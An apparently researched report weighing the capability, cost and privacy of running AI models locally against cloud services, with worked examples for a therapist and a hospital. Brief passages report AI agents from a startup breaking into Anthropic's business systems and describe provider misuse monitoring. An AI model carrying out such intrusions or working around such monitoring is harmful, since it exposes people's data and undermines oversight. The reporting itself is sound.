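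The effect can be large on multiple-choice questions. One of the exams offers ten options per question, so if twenty programs guessed independently at random, at least one would be right about 88% of the time. Real models aren't guessing on most questions, and a lucky answer is less likely on the open-ended reasoning problems. Even so, 71.3% is the better guide to what a person with one model would get.

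Success on the chat questions was loosely defined. An AI judge compared each local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, then among the best open-weight models, and a win or a tie counted as success. gpt-oss-120b scored 89.2%, while GPT-5, a much stronger closed model from the same company, scored 81.9%. This ranking probably reflects the judge's bias toward certain styles and lengths as much as the quality of the answers. The test still shows that local models write acceptable replies to ordinary requests.

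The gap was wider on the reasoning problems, which had reference answers. The best local model solved 67.3% of them and GPT-5 solved 82.9%. On the harder problems that only larger models could solve, local models improved from 7.9% in 2023 to 31.7% in 2025. Local models did best on creative work and worst on architecture and engineering, where all of them combined managed only about 60%.

A summary like the therapist's is one of the easier tasks for the model, because everything it needs is in the note. Answering whether two drugs interact would depend on the model's memory and reasoning, where it is weaker.

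### Months behind, or years

Estimates of how far local AI trails the cloud range from a few months to several years. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the machines and tests each estimate covers.

The shortest estimates of the lag cover open-weight models of any size. In May 2026 Epoch AI put this lag at four months, with a gap in scores about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its estimate in October 2025 was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change as a slight widening.

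Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think the gap between open and closed models is closing. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, they divided the history of language models into three periods, gave the models of each period the tests that mattered at the time, and measured how long an open-weight model took to match the first leading closed one. It took 8.5 months in the period of reasoning models, which began in September 2024. In the current period of agents, it took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2.

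They conclude that the time halves with each period. Three periods are limited evidence for that, and the last halving depends on choosing Opus 4.5 as the starting point. Their result is also compatible with Epoch AI's, because by the time an open-weight model matches the first model of a new kind, closed developers have usually released a better one. In June, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with GPT-5.4, which was then 3.4 months old, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

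People at home can run only the smaller open-weight models. In August 2025 Epoch AI looked at models that fit on one top gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. It found that they matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a model with 32 billion weights that the Korean company LG released in July 2025 scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions, 82% on a broad knowledge test and 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75%, 84% and 52 about seven months earlier, in December 2024.

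A year later the lag was probably similar or a little shorter. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, in August 2026. Tunguz reports in *Birds Don't Fly Like Planes, Neither Does AI* that it scored 52 on the same index, one point above GLM-5.2, which has about 28 times as many weights. It also matched GPT-5.4, which was about half a year old. Qwen3.8-27B runs on a laptop. DeLong (2026) describes testing four local models on a high-end MacBook Pro at the time of Qwen3.8-27B's launch in *Going Deeply into the Weeds & Standing Up a New Local LLM*.

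This result seems almost too good. At a conference earlier in the summer, Osman had predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on a single RTX 5090 by late 2027, and called the estimate conservative. He based it on a study of 51 open-weight models, which found that the number of weights needed for a given score halved about every three and a half months. At that rate, shrinking GLM-5.2's 744 billion weights to the roughly 55 billion that fit on the card would take about 13 months. Judged by the index, it took only a few months. Either the trend has sped up greatly, or the index doesn't measure some of what makes the larger model useful.

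Both may be true, but there are good reasons to doubt the index. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open-weight models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than the scores suggest. Small models also hold less knowledge, and Tunguz explains that they have to reason their way to answers a larger model can often recall. That reasoning takes tokens, which a laptop generates slowly. Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits takes up 13.5 GB, so an M4 Max could produce at most about 40 tokens a second. A question that needed 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than four minutes.

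Public benchmarks also make large open-weight models look better than they are. Cloutier and colleagues say developers can easily build training exercises that closely resemble a published test. In 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed by roughly eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private, and by four to six months on public ones. If the private tests are the better guide, the public ones understate the gap by almost half. Newer results on particular skills fall in between. In autumn 2026 Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability and about seven months in working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs.

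Long tasks probably widen the gap further, though the evidence for this is weaker. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their combined benchmarks, but their firm still prefers Fable for daily work. They attribute this largely to the limits of benchmarks and partly to the tools Anthropic has built around its model.

Personal machines are also slower. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same open-weight models on 245 multi-step tasks, using an M4 Max Mac and a server with eight data-centre chips. Accuracy was only about two points lower on the Mac, but the work took about eleven times as long. Waiting 30 seconds for a summary is fine, but when a model has to take 50 steps in a row, the same slowdown can stretch a task from minutes to hours.

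In July 2026 the policy researcher Miles Brundage gave a much longer estimate, that personal hardware is years behind data centres. That seems too long for a gaming card or a 128 GB laptop given the benchmark results, even if the measured lag is doubled to allow for tuned scores. It looks about right for phones. Osman, who is very optimistic about local AI, says that an iPhone can now match GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so the lag is about two years. Most people own a phone or an ordinary laptop, not the machines on which the shorter estimates depend.

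### New laptop models in autumn 2026

In November 2026, Edge0 (2026) released Edge0-145B, an open-weight model with 145 billion weights. On a compatible laptop, it uses up to 29 GB of memory and generates more than 80 tokens a second.

At 4 bits each, 145 billion weights would fill 72.5 GB. Fitting them into 29 GB would leave 1.6 bits per weight, so the software either rounds the weights very heavily or leaves some on the disk until it needs them. The speed implies that it also reads only a small part of the model for each token, since an M4 Max producing 80 tokens a second would have time to read less than 7 GB per token.

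Edge0 describes the model's coding and reasoning results as "competitive with specific frontier cloud models", which is a narrower claim than matching the best. The hardware figures matter even if the model is some way behind, because a laptop with 32 or 48 GB of memory costs much less than one with 128 GB. However, Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that sustained increases in memory prices would slow the spread of larger local models.

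These newer models are also harder to compare with earlier ones, because Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its index on 27 October and its scores aren't comparable with those from the old version. The new version is the first to rely mostly on private data, which should make it harder for developers to tune their models to the test. Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 20 on it in November, among the best results for a model with its number of active weights. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the old version in August, but much of the difference may come from the change of test.

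## What each option costs

Anyone with a good laptop can download Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, and run it at home, or pay a company to run the same model in a data centre. In August 2025 the company's service cost 10 cents per million input tokens and 45 cents per million output tokens, according to prices that Saad-Falcon and colleagues collected. If each of the therapist's session notes is about 1,000 tokens long and each summary about 500, summarising 2,000 notes would cost 65 cents. A home machine can rarely match that price.

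### Why a data centre answers more cheaply

A laptop has one user, so it generates only one token each time it reads the model's weights. A data-centre chip can use each reading for many users' conversations and generate 64 tokens or more.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured how batching affects energy use on Nvidia's B200 chip. Running Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the chip used 6,449 joules per question when it handled one at a time and 548 when it handled 64 together. Its power draw rose only about three and a half times, from 255 watts to 883. At those power levels, one question alone would take about 25 seconds and all 64 together about 40. Across three models, batching raised accuracy per joule 11 to 20 times. Accuracy per joule is the share of correct answers divided by the energy per question.

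Larger batches slow each user's output a little. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) timed a model of similar size on one A100, an older data-centre chip. With 384 requests running at once, each user got a new token every 47 milliseconds, and with 512 requests, every 57 milliseconds. Even the slower rate is about 17 tokens a second, faster than most people read.

Data centres also have more efficient chips. Running the same models one question at a time, the B200 achieved about 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of Apple's M4 Max. Because it also finished sooner, its accuracy per joule was 1.6 to 2.3 times as high. With the gain from batching included, the data centre is about 30 times as energy-efficient on the two models for which both measurements exist.

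Those measurements cover only the processors, not cooling or the rest of the building, but cooling could not plausibly make up for a 30-fold difference. Phones are a partial exception. With a model of 4 billion weights, an iPhone 16 Pro used about 350 joules per question and the M4 Max about 840. The phone was much slower but used less energy because it drew so little power.

Electricity is a small part of the bill. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, an answer from Qwen3-8B on the M4 Max uses about six hundredths of a cent of electricity. The machine is the larger expense, and a data centre spreads it over its customers. A therapist who writes eight 15-second summaries a day keeps a computer busy for only two minutes. A provider whose customers work different hours can keep its chips busy for much more of the day, which lowers the hardware cost of each answer. Amazon offered the same saving when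 it began renting out servers.

### The break-even point

A machine pays for itself if it replaces enough tokens that its owner would otherwise have bought. The monthly number is:

*break-even tokens = (hardware cost ÷ months of use + electricity + staff) ÷ cloud price per token*

Suppose someone buys a $4,000 machine, keeps it for 36 months, spends $10 a month on electricity and counts their own time as free. The total cost is $121 a month. Memory bandwidth limits an M4 Max running Qwen3-32B at 4 bits to 34 tokens a second. At that speed, the break-even point depends almost entirely on the cloud price.

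| Cloud price per million output tokens | Tokens needed each month | Hours of writing at 34 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| $50 (a frontier model) | 2.4 million | 20 |
| $10 (Claude Sonnet 5) | 12 million | 99 |
| $0.45 (Qwen3-32B in a data centre) | 269 million | 2,199 |
| $0.30 (about the price of a small hosted model) | 404 million | 3,298 |

The last two rows are impossible because they need more hours than the roughly 730 in a month. Running nonstop for 30 days, the machine would produce about 88 million tokens, at a cost of at least $1.37 per million. If a company sells the same model for less than that, using the company's service is cheaper no matter how much the owner uses the machine.

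The calculation ignores input tokens. A computer reads a prompt faster than it writes, so it would process more than 88 million tokens if the work involved long documents and short answers. But providers also charge less for input, so counting it would change the figures more than the conclusion.

The first row compares a small local model with a much stronger cloud model, so it overstates how much running AI locally saves. If the small model is good enough for the job, the user could also rent it for 45 cents. Most of the saving comes from switching to a smaller model, which doesn't require buying hardware. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated sending easy questions to local models and hard ones to the cloud, and they also attributed most of the savings to the smaller models, since the local hardware was less efficient.

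Someone who already owns a suitable computer pays only for electricity. If the M4 Max draws 240 watts, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured with a small model, and generates 34 tokens a second, the electricity costs about 29 cents per million tokens. That is a little cheaper than renting Qwen3-32B and far cheaper than a frontier model. The therapist's 160 summaries a month come to 80,000 output tokens, which would cost $4 at the frontier price. Using a laptop the therapist already owns would save most of that $4, but buying a $4,000 machine for that saving would make no financial sense.

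### Three published comparisons

Zhang and colleagues argue that an organisation's own server is cheap as well as private. Their example is a mid-sized hospital that sends a model 15 requests a second for 12 hours a day. In a year it would use 121 billion input tokens and 60.6 billion output tokens, which would cost about $900,000 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o, though the paper's introduction gives $1.5 million. They write that a server with four A100 chips could do the work for a single payment of $150,000.

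But the hospital wouldn't be running GPT-4o on that server. The models that Zhang and colleagues test have between 7 billion and 30 billion weights, and renting one of those costs far less than renting GPT-4o. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Optimal Foundation Model Deployment Portfolio for Transportation Management*, list Llama-3.1-8B at 18 cents per million tokens in January 2026. At that price, a year of the hospital's use would cost about $33,000, and at the August 2025 price of Qwen3-32B it would cost about $39,000. Spread over three years, the server costs $50,000 a year before electricity and staff.

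The result is close enough that other assumptions could reverse it. Four A100s at $15,000 each, a price that appears in two of these studies, come to $20,000 a year without the rest of the server. A host might also charge extra for the hospital's four adapted versions of the model. On the other hand, the traffic is very heavy, at 648,000 requests a day, or 216 for each of 3,000 people. At a tenth of that, renting would cost about $3,300 a year, while the cost of a server already bought would stay the same.

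In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of running nine open-weight models on an organisation's own hardware with the cost of using five closed models. They worked out how many tokens the hardware could produce in business hours, priced that many tokens at each closed provider's rates, and counted the months until the savings covered the price of the chips. For small models, a $2,000 gaming card paid for itself within about three months. The hardware for medium-sized models, one or two data-centre chips, took between 2 and 34 months, and the hardware for the largest models took between 4 and 69.

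The short payback period depends on the card being busy throughout the working day. Pan and colleagues recommend small models to companies that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, but they calculate payback for a card producing between 95 million and 127 million. At 10 million, the card would take more than two years to pay for itself compared with using GPT-5, rather than the 2.3 months listed in the published table for the best small model.

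The payback also depends on comparing open-weight models only with closed ones. Against the hosted price of Qwen3-32B, the same card would take about six years to pay for itself, even at full use. For gpt-oss-120b, which Pan and colleagues run on two A100s, using the hosted price lengthens the payback from 31 months to more than 55 years. They acknowledge that they also leave out staff and maintenance costs.

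They also assume that an A100 produces 190 tokens a second when it runs a model with 70 billion weights, which counts against local hardware. The A100 that Zhang and colleagues timed produced about 8,000 tokens a second while serving 384 requests at once. Its model had about a ninth as many weights, but the rest of the gap probably comes from batching, and an organisation with enough simultaneous users can batch requests just as a cloud company does. A $15,000 chip costs $417 a month over 36 months. At 8,000 tokens a second, it would need only about 80 busy hours a month to match a hosted price of 18 cents per million tokens, not counting the rest of the server, power and staff.

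Cheng and colleagues do include hosted open-weight models, and this changes which option is cheapest. Their example is a traffic control centre that uses AI to watch road cameras and draft reports. A $1,600 graphics card, spread over 36 months, costs $44 a month. The card is cheaper than GPT-4o if the centre analyses more than 8 camera images an hour, but the centre would have to analyse more than 309 for the card to be cheaper than a hosted open-weight model that can read images. The centre analyses 200 an hour, so the hosted model is the cheapest of the three. The gap is wider for text, where the card would need to handle about 2,700 requests an hour to be cheaper than hosted Llama-3.1-8B, and the busiest text task produces 120.

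The cheapest plan that meets every quality requirement costs $34 a month and uses none of the centre's own hardware. It rents open-weight models for four tasks and a small closed model for the fifth. The cheapest plan with only closed models costs $1,110. The quality scores are illustrative rather than measured, so a real centre might need a better model for some tasks. The result also depends on price. If the hosted image model cost twice as much, the card would break even at 154 images an hour, and the centre should buy it.

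### Subscriptions, agents and staff

Many people pay for a chatbot by the month, not by the token. An extra question costs them nothing until they reach the plan's usage limit, so the comparison is between the machine and the monthly fee. The $4,000 machine, which uses $10 of electricity a month, would take 400 months to become cheaper than a $20 monthly subscription. Against a $200 plan it would take 21 months, which a heavy user could reasonably consider if the local model can do what they use the subscription for.

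Agents can make paying by the token much more expensive. A model keeps no memory between calls, so an agent program usually sends the whole record of the task again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, a 50-step session sends about 2.5 million input tokens in total, although the final record is only 100,000 tokens long. At Claude Sonnet 5's input price of $2 per million tokens, that costs about $5. One session every working day would cost about $100 a month, not far below the machine's $121.

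Providers usually charge much less for text they have just processed, which can cut this bill substantially. Long tasks also take far longer on the local machine than in the cloud. Still, agents are probably the best case for buying hardware on cost alone, because they use a lot of tokens, can work overnight, and often do routine steps that a smaller model can manage. Hosted small models are cheaper here too, though. The same 2.5 million tokens would cost about 25 cents at the August 2025 price of Qwen3-32B.

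Staff time usually adds more to the cost of local AI than to the cost of cloud AI. Somebody has to install the software, choose and test the models, update them and fix whatever breaks. If that takes one hour a month at $40 an hour, the monthly cost of the $121 machine rises to $161. For the hospital, a quarter of the time of an administrator who costs $120,000 a year would cost $30,000, almost as much as the bill for renting the model. Cloud services need some staff too, but an organisation with its own server also has to do the maintenance that a provider would otherwise do.

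### The memory shortage

A memory shortage has made local AI more expensive in 2026, because running models locally depends on memory. Companies building AI data centres are buying so much of it that supply agreements and advance AI orders now take up about half of available capacity, according to the market research firm IDC. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reports IDC's December forecast that the average price of a smartphone will rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027. IDC expects PC prices to rise 15.7% in 2027 and expects no relief until the second half of 2028, partly because manufacturers are likely to send new memory to AI and servers first.

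PC prices have already risen by about 20% in the first three quarters of the year, according to 凤凰网's *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same forecast. IDC expects an increase of 34.8% in the fourth quarter. Such forecasts change quickly. In August, IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) predicted a larger fall in phone sales than the 14% IDC now expects, though its price forecast was almost the same.

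Prices have risen faster for the machines that enthusiasts buy for AI, because memory makes up so much of their cost. Digital Matters' *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (2026) traces the price of a Framework desktop computer with 128 GB of memory, which was $1,999 when it was announced in February 2025, $2,459 in January 2026 and $3,449 in October. Spread over three years, with $10 a month for electricity, its monthly cost rose from $66 to $106, and the number of cloud tokens it has to replace to break even grew in proportion. The headline overstates the general trend, since the prices of the other machines in the article rose by 18% to about 65%, but these are all large increases for hardware that hasn't changed.

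Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI, went on sale in October 2025 with 128 GB of memory for $3,999. A year later Nvidia introduced a version with half the memory, starting at $4,999 (Kampman, 2026, *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*). By late November 2026 the cheapest 128 GB machine in stock with the Spark's chip cost $7,901, according to Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026). That machine has half the memory bandwidth of the M4 Max, so it could write at most 17 tokens a second with Qwen3-32B. Even running nonstop, it would cost more than $5 per million tokens. Machines with 128 GB and a rival AMD chip started at $3,499.99, still less than the $4,000 in the example.

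Cloud prices haven't followed. Digital Matters reports that Anthropic cancelled a planned September increase that would have raised the price of Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 to $3 per million input tokens and from $10 to $15 per million output tokens. That is one company's decision about one model, and cloud companies also have to buy expensive memory. But they spread its cost over thousands of customers, while the owner of a desktop machine pays for all 128 GB.

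The shortage will probably affect people with little money most. IDC expects manufacturers to sell about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. It also advises anyone who needs a laptop to buy one now, while some deals still offer 16 GB of memory for under $500. gpt-oss-20b needs roughly that much memory to run comfortably, so the minimum price of useful local AI may soon rise noticeably.

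### When running a model locally saves money

Local AI is cheaper for people who already own a capable computer and have work that a small model does well, particularly if they would otherwise pay frontier-model prices. It can also be cheaper for an organisation with enough steady, heavy traffic to keep its own chips busy, as long as it already employs people who can run servers. Buying a machine for occasional use almost never saves money.

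These comparisons leave out the cost of arranging a cloud contract suitable for sensitive data, since an organisation that holds such data can't just use the cheapest host. *HARISSA* notes that a suitable contract requires legal review, IT staff and budget, and that rural and independent hospitals adopt AI at lower rates. At August 2025 prices, a hosted Qwen3-32B would write every session summary of the therapist's 30-year career for less than $20, which is far less than the cost of an hour of a lawyer's time. A small practice might therefore spend less overall by using its existing laptop, even though tokens are cheaper in the cloud.

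Cost often gives larger organisations an acceptable reason for a choice they prefer on other grounds, as it did for the managers in King's survey who wanted their own computers. Zhang and colleagues list privacy before cost in their case for the hospital's server, and privacy is the stronger argument. On the figures above, keeping patients' records in the building would cost the hospital about $17,000 a year more than using a hosted model, plus staff and electricity, and many hospitals would consider that worth paying.

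## Who can see the data in each case

A hospital that spends an extra $17,000 a year to run its own server is paying to keep outsiders from reading its patients' records. Whether this is worth the money depends on who could have read the records in the cloud and how well the hospital protects its own machines.

### From the browser to the provider's storage

When the therapist pastes a session note into a chatbot, the browser encrypts the note before sending it. The internet company and anyone listening on the wifi can see that the laptop is contacting OpenAI or Anthropic, but they can't read the note. An employer who manages the laptop may have set it up so they can read the note.

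Prompts sent to a cloud model are encrypted in transit, not sent "in plain text" as Olejnik writes in *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk*, but the provider's servers have to decrypt them into plain text before the model can process them. Olejnik adds that some smaller services also pass prompts through several other companies, each of which can read them.

Providers then usually store the conversation, partly so that the user can return to it. How long they keep it depends on the company, the type of account and often one setting. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules of six American developers. The study drew on 28 documents, including six for OpenAI, because the main privacy policies often left out what happens to chats. The table gives the rules for consumer chatbots as of May 2025, updated for a change Anthropic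 made that September.

| Company | Trains on chats by default | Lets users opt out | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently, from a notice in the chatbot | Not stated | Indefinitely |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 30 days for users who opt out of training, otherwise five years |
| Google | Yes | Yes, though the route is unclear | 18 months, or three years if a person has reviewed the chat |
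| Meta | Yes | Not stated | Indefinitely |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | For a limited time |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Indefinitely, unless the user deletes them |

These are the defaults, and all six companies appear to keep some chats indefinitely for safety investigations or quality checks. *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, adds that companies may keep feedback on answers for three to ten years, even if the user deletes the account.

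### Training on chats

A model trained on users' chats can repeat them to someone else, but a single note is a tiny part of the training text, and Anthropic says it trains its models not to disclose personal data. Deleting the note after training doesn't remove its influence on the weights. According to *Position*, the chatbot Grok trains on all user data by default, and users can't reverse training that has already happened.

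For the therapist, the training setting probably matters mainly because it affects how long chats are stored. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if a user leaves training on, about 60 times as long as if they turn it off. This gives a thief, a court or a curious employee far longer to get at them.

Of the six companies, only Microsoft told users that it removes names, addresses and similar details from chats before training on them. Others may do the same without saying so. Even without those details, a session note that describes a patient's job, illness and divorce could identify the patient to anyone who knows them.

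AI companies generally don't train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees, while consumers have to find the setting and turn it off. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system. A therapist who uses a personal subscription for patient notes is on the consumer tier.

### The people who may read a chat

Most conversations go through automated checks and no employee sees them, but each company makes exceptions. Google and OpenAI use people to review some chats for training, and Google asks users not to enter "any data you would not want a reviewer to see". Meta has used contract workers for this, some of whom told reporters that they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the transcripts.

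Anthropic has published unusually detailed rules for its most capable models, which include Claude Fable 5.2. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that since June 2026 the company has kept prompts and answers for 30 days, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read them. If an automated system flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter. Flagged conversations may be kept longer than 30 days.

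If Anthropic follows these rules, an employee is very unlikely to read a routine session summary. A note that describes a patient's violent plans is more likely to trigger a flag than a note about insomnia, so the most sensitive notes may also be the ones a person is most likely to read.

Contractors can also expose data, because each has its own security. Hackers broke into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Chatbot users had not chosen Mercor and had probably never heard of it. Tom's Hardware reports that Mercor now faces class-action lawsuits over the leaked personal information, and that Meta paused its contracts with the company. A group also used what the hack revealed about Anthropic's naming habits to find and use Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted.

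### Shared chats and break-ins

Chats can leak without an attacker. ChatGPT users could create a link to share a conversation, and OpenAI made some of these shared chats available to search engines. It withdrew the feature after a public outcry in 2025. King and colleagues found that Amazon also made shared chats available to search engines, with the user's name removed. A therapist who shared a summary with a colleague this way could have exposed it to anyone who searched for the right words.

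In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales, HR and IT. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that some customers' contact and account details were also exposed. Anthropic said the agents never reached customers' conversations, its source code or its model weights.

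Anthropic is not a neutral source, but Cathedral's list of what it reached doesn't include conversations either. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic also says that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside products. If so, the systems closer to the conversations were harder to enter. But Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, so a criminal with more time might have gone further.

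For the therapist, a leak like this would reveal that the practice uses Claude, along with an email address. Someone could use that to write a convincing fake invoice, but it would be much less harmful than a leak of the notes.

### Courts and police

The largest known demand for chat records came from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that it had trained its models on Times articles without permission. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would normally have deleted, so that the publishers could search them for copies of their work. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, the court reasoned that even short-lived data can be crucial once a lawsuit has begun.

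The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with most businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. ChatGPT had about 700 million users that August. Almost none of them were involved in the lawsuit, but OpenAI now had to keep chats they had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments. District judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection, noting that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

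OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI says in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that it still holds some data from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team can open it. The agreement between the two sides excluded chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It also required OpenAI to keep saving the output of certain accounts.

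Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports that the publishers separately asked for a sample of 120 million logs to search, settled for 20 million, and received them in December 2025 with so much blacked out that the court called the sample unusable. Blacking out text protects users but can also hide evidence, so the publishers had reason to want less of it and OpenAI had reason to want more.

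In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and concealing its tools for searching them. They said an OpenAI engineer had testified that the company already had a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations, which it used to check for copying. The judge had not decided the main copyright question by early November, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

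The harm to any one user was probably small, since the publishers were looking for newspaper articles and got a redacted sample. But the case showed that a court can stop a provider from deleting the chats of millions of people at once, most of whom have no say in the case. OpenAI says it removes deleted chats within 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them", and other providers make the same exception.

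Police demands are usually narrower. In a case that became public in October 2025, US homeland security investigators used a warrant to get a ChatGPT user's records from OpenAI. Investigators can also search a suspect's laptop, but the suspect normally finds out. When they go to a provider, a US court can forbid the company from telling its customer.

Governments may also want information without naming a suspect. Stanley (2025), in *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, notes that one security centre recommended that the US government work with AI companies to share "suspicious patterns of user behavior". A provider can share such patterns only if it has the conversations to analyse.

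### What a contract can protect

Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider discards each prompt and answer after processing. These agreements are mainly for businesses that use a provider's models in their own software. OpenAI says the preservation order in the New York Times case didn't affect customers with zero retention, because it had never stored their data. Not storing data is probably the best protection against a court order or a later break-in.

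The provider still has to offer zero retention, though. When Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule in June 2026, businesses with zero retention had to give it up for any workspace that used the new model, even if they reached the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Many banks, hospitals and law firms objected.

Anthropic responded in September with a compromise, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A customer can keep the stored conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans them for signs of misuse and sends any alerts to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Until this is ready, some customers can have zero retention. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, calls this backing away, which is fair as far as Anthropic's own storage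 goes. But The Stack, a technology news site, points out that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. It also reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

Anthropic designed the scheme with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. A therapist working alone has no such influence over the terms. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default, and customers must qualify for an exception.

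Health-data agreements, the contracts that HIPAA requires, are easier to get. They limit what the company may do with the records and make it report breaches. But its servers can still read the text, and the agreements may not cover every product. Anthropic, for example, tells customers with such an agreement to check which set-ups can use its newest models.

Regional hosting keeps data in a chosen country or group of countries. This can help, as suggested by the fact that OpenAI's stored data excluded European chats. It protects less against American authorities if the provider is American, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets them demand data that a US company controls even when the servers are abroad.

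Customers can check some of this by reading the contract, looking at their settings, and asking for reports from outside auditors. A bank that keeps the logs in its own account can see what is in them and who has opened them. But no customer can look inside the provider's servers to confirm that it kept no second copy, or that a deleted chat has gone from every backup. Olejnik is right that promises about data are hard to verify, though a company that breaks a contract risks lawsuits and the loss of its business customers. The 78 million conversations came to light because the publishers could question an OpenAI engineer under oath, which few customers will do. Sealed services that use confidential computing try to provide technical proof, so that customers have to take less on trust.

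### How data leaves a local machine

Olejnik recommends running models locally and writes, "Your data never leaves your device. No third party can access it." This is true of the model's computation, but not necessarily of the program around the model or of the laptop.

Many programs send telemetry (usage statistics and crash reports) to their makers. Telemetry usually doesn't include the text of conversations, but a crash report may contain some of what was in memory. If the software is open source, outsiders can read the code to see what it sends. Users of closed software depend on the maker's description, much as they do with a cloud provider, although a technically skilled user can watch the program's network traffic.

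Data leaks more often through tools. If a local model searches the web, the search terms go to a search company, and the model could put a patient's rare diagnosis in the query. An add-on that checks a calendar or sends email passes text to the calendar or email service. Choosing one of Ollama's cloud models by mistake sends the entire prompt off the computer.

Backups can send locally stored data to a cloud company without anyone noticing. If a program saves its chat history in the user's documents folder, the laptop may copy it to Apple, Google or Microsoft every night. The therapist who avoided sending the note to an AI company has then given it to another cloud company, possibly without the contract that health-care law requires.

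The therapist can check that the model runs locally by disconnecting the laptop from the internet and asking for a summary. This won't show whether the program sends saved text when the connection comes back. Blocking the program with a firewall, which controls what each program may send, is a stronger safeguard, as is turning off web search and choosing which folders to back up.

Malware is the most serious risk on many personal machines. It can read the saved chats, the original notes and often the passwords stored in the browser. Local AI adds a new way for malware to arrive, because users download models and the programs that run them from public sites. Some older model formats can contain code that runs when a program opens the file, while newer ones hold little more than numbers and settings. Add-ons and scripts installed alongside a model can do anything ordinary software can.

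Digital Applied, an AI consultancy, reports that companies most often blamed malware in public model and code collections for their AI-related breaches, with 35% citing it. This figure is a poor guide to the risk of running a model at home because it covers code as well as models, and a company that uses only cloud AI can also download malicious code. It does suggest that people should be careful about where they get their software.

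Running AI locally creates the risk of leaving a server open to the internet. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. People change this setting to use a powerful desktop from a phone or a second laptop, and some make the machine reachable by everyone. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 publicly reachable Ollama machines in 130 countries. A stranger who finds one can at least use the model at the owner's expense, and may be able to read private data if the owner has connected the model to documents or a chat history.

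A thief gets very little from a laptop with an encrypted disk if the laptop is switched off and has a good password. Without encryption, the thief can read the notes and chat history by connecting the disk to another computer. Under American health-care law, a practice that loses unencrypted patient records generally has to notify the patients, while one that loses properly encrypted records doesn't.

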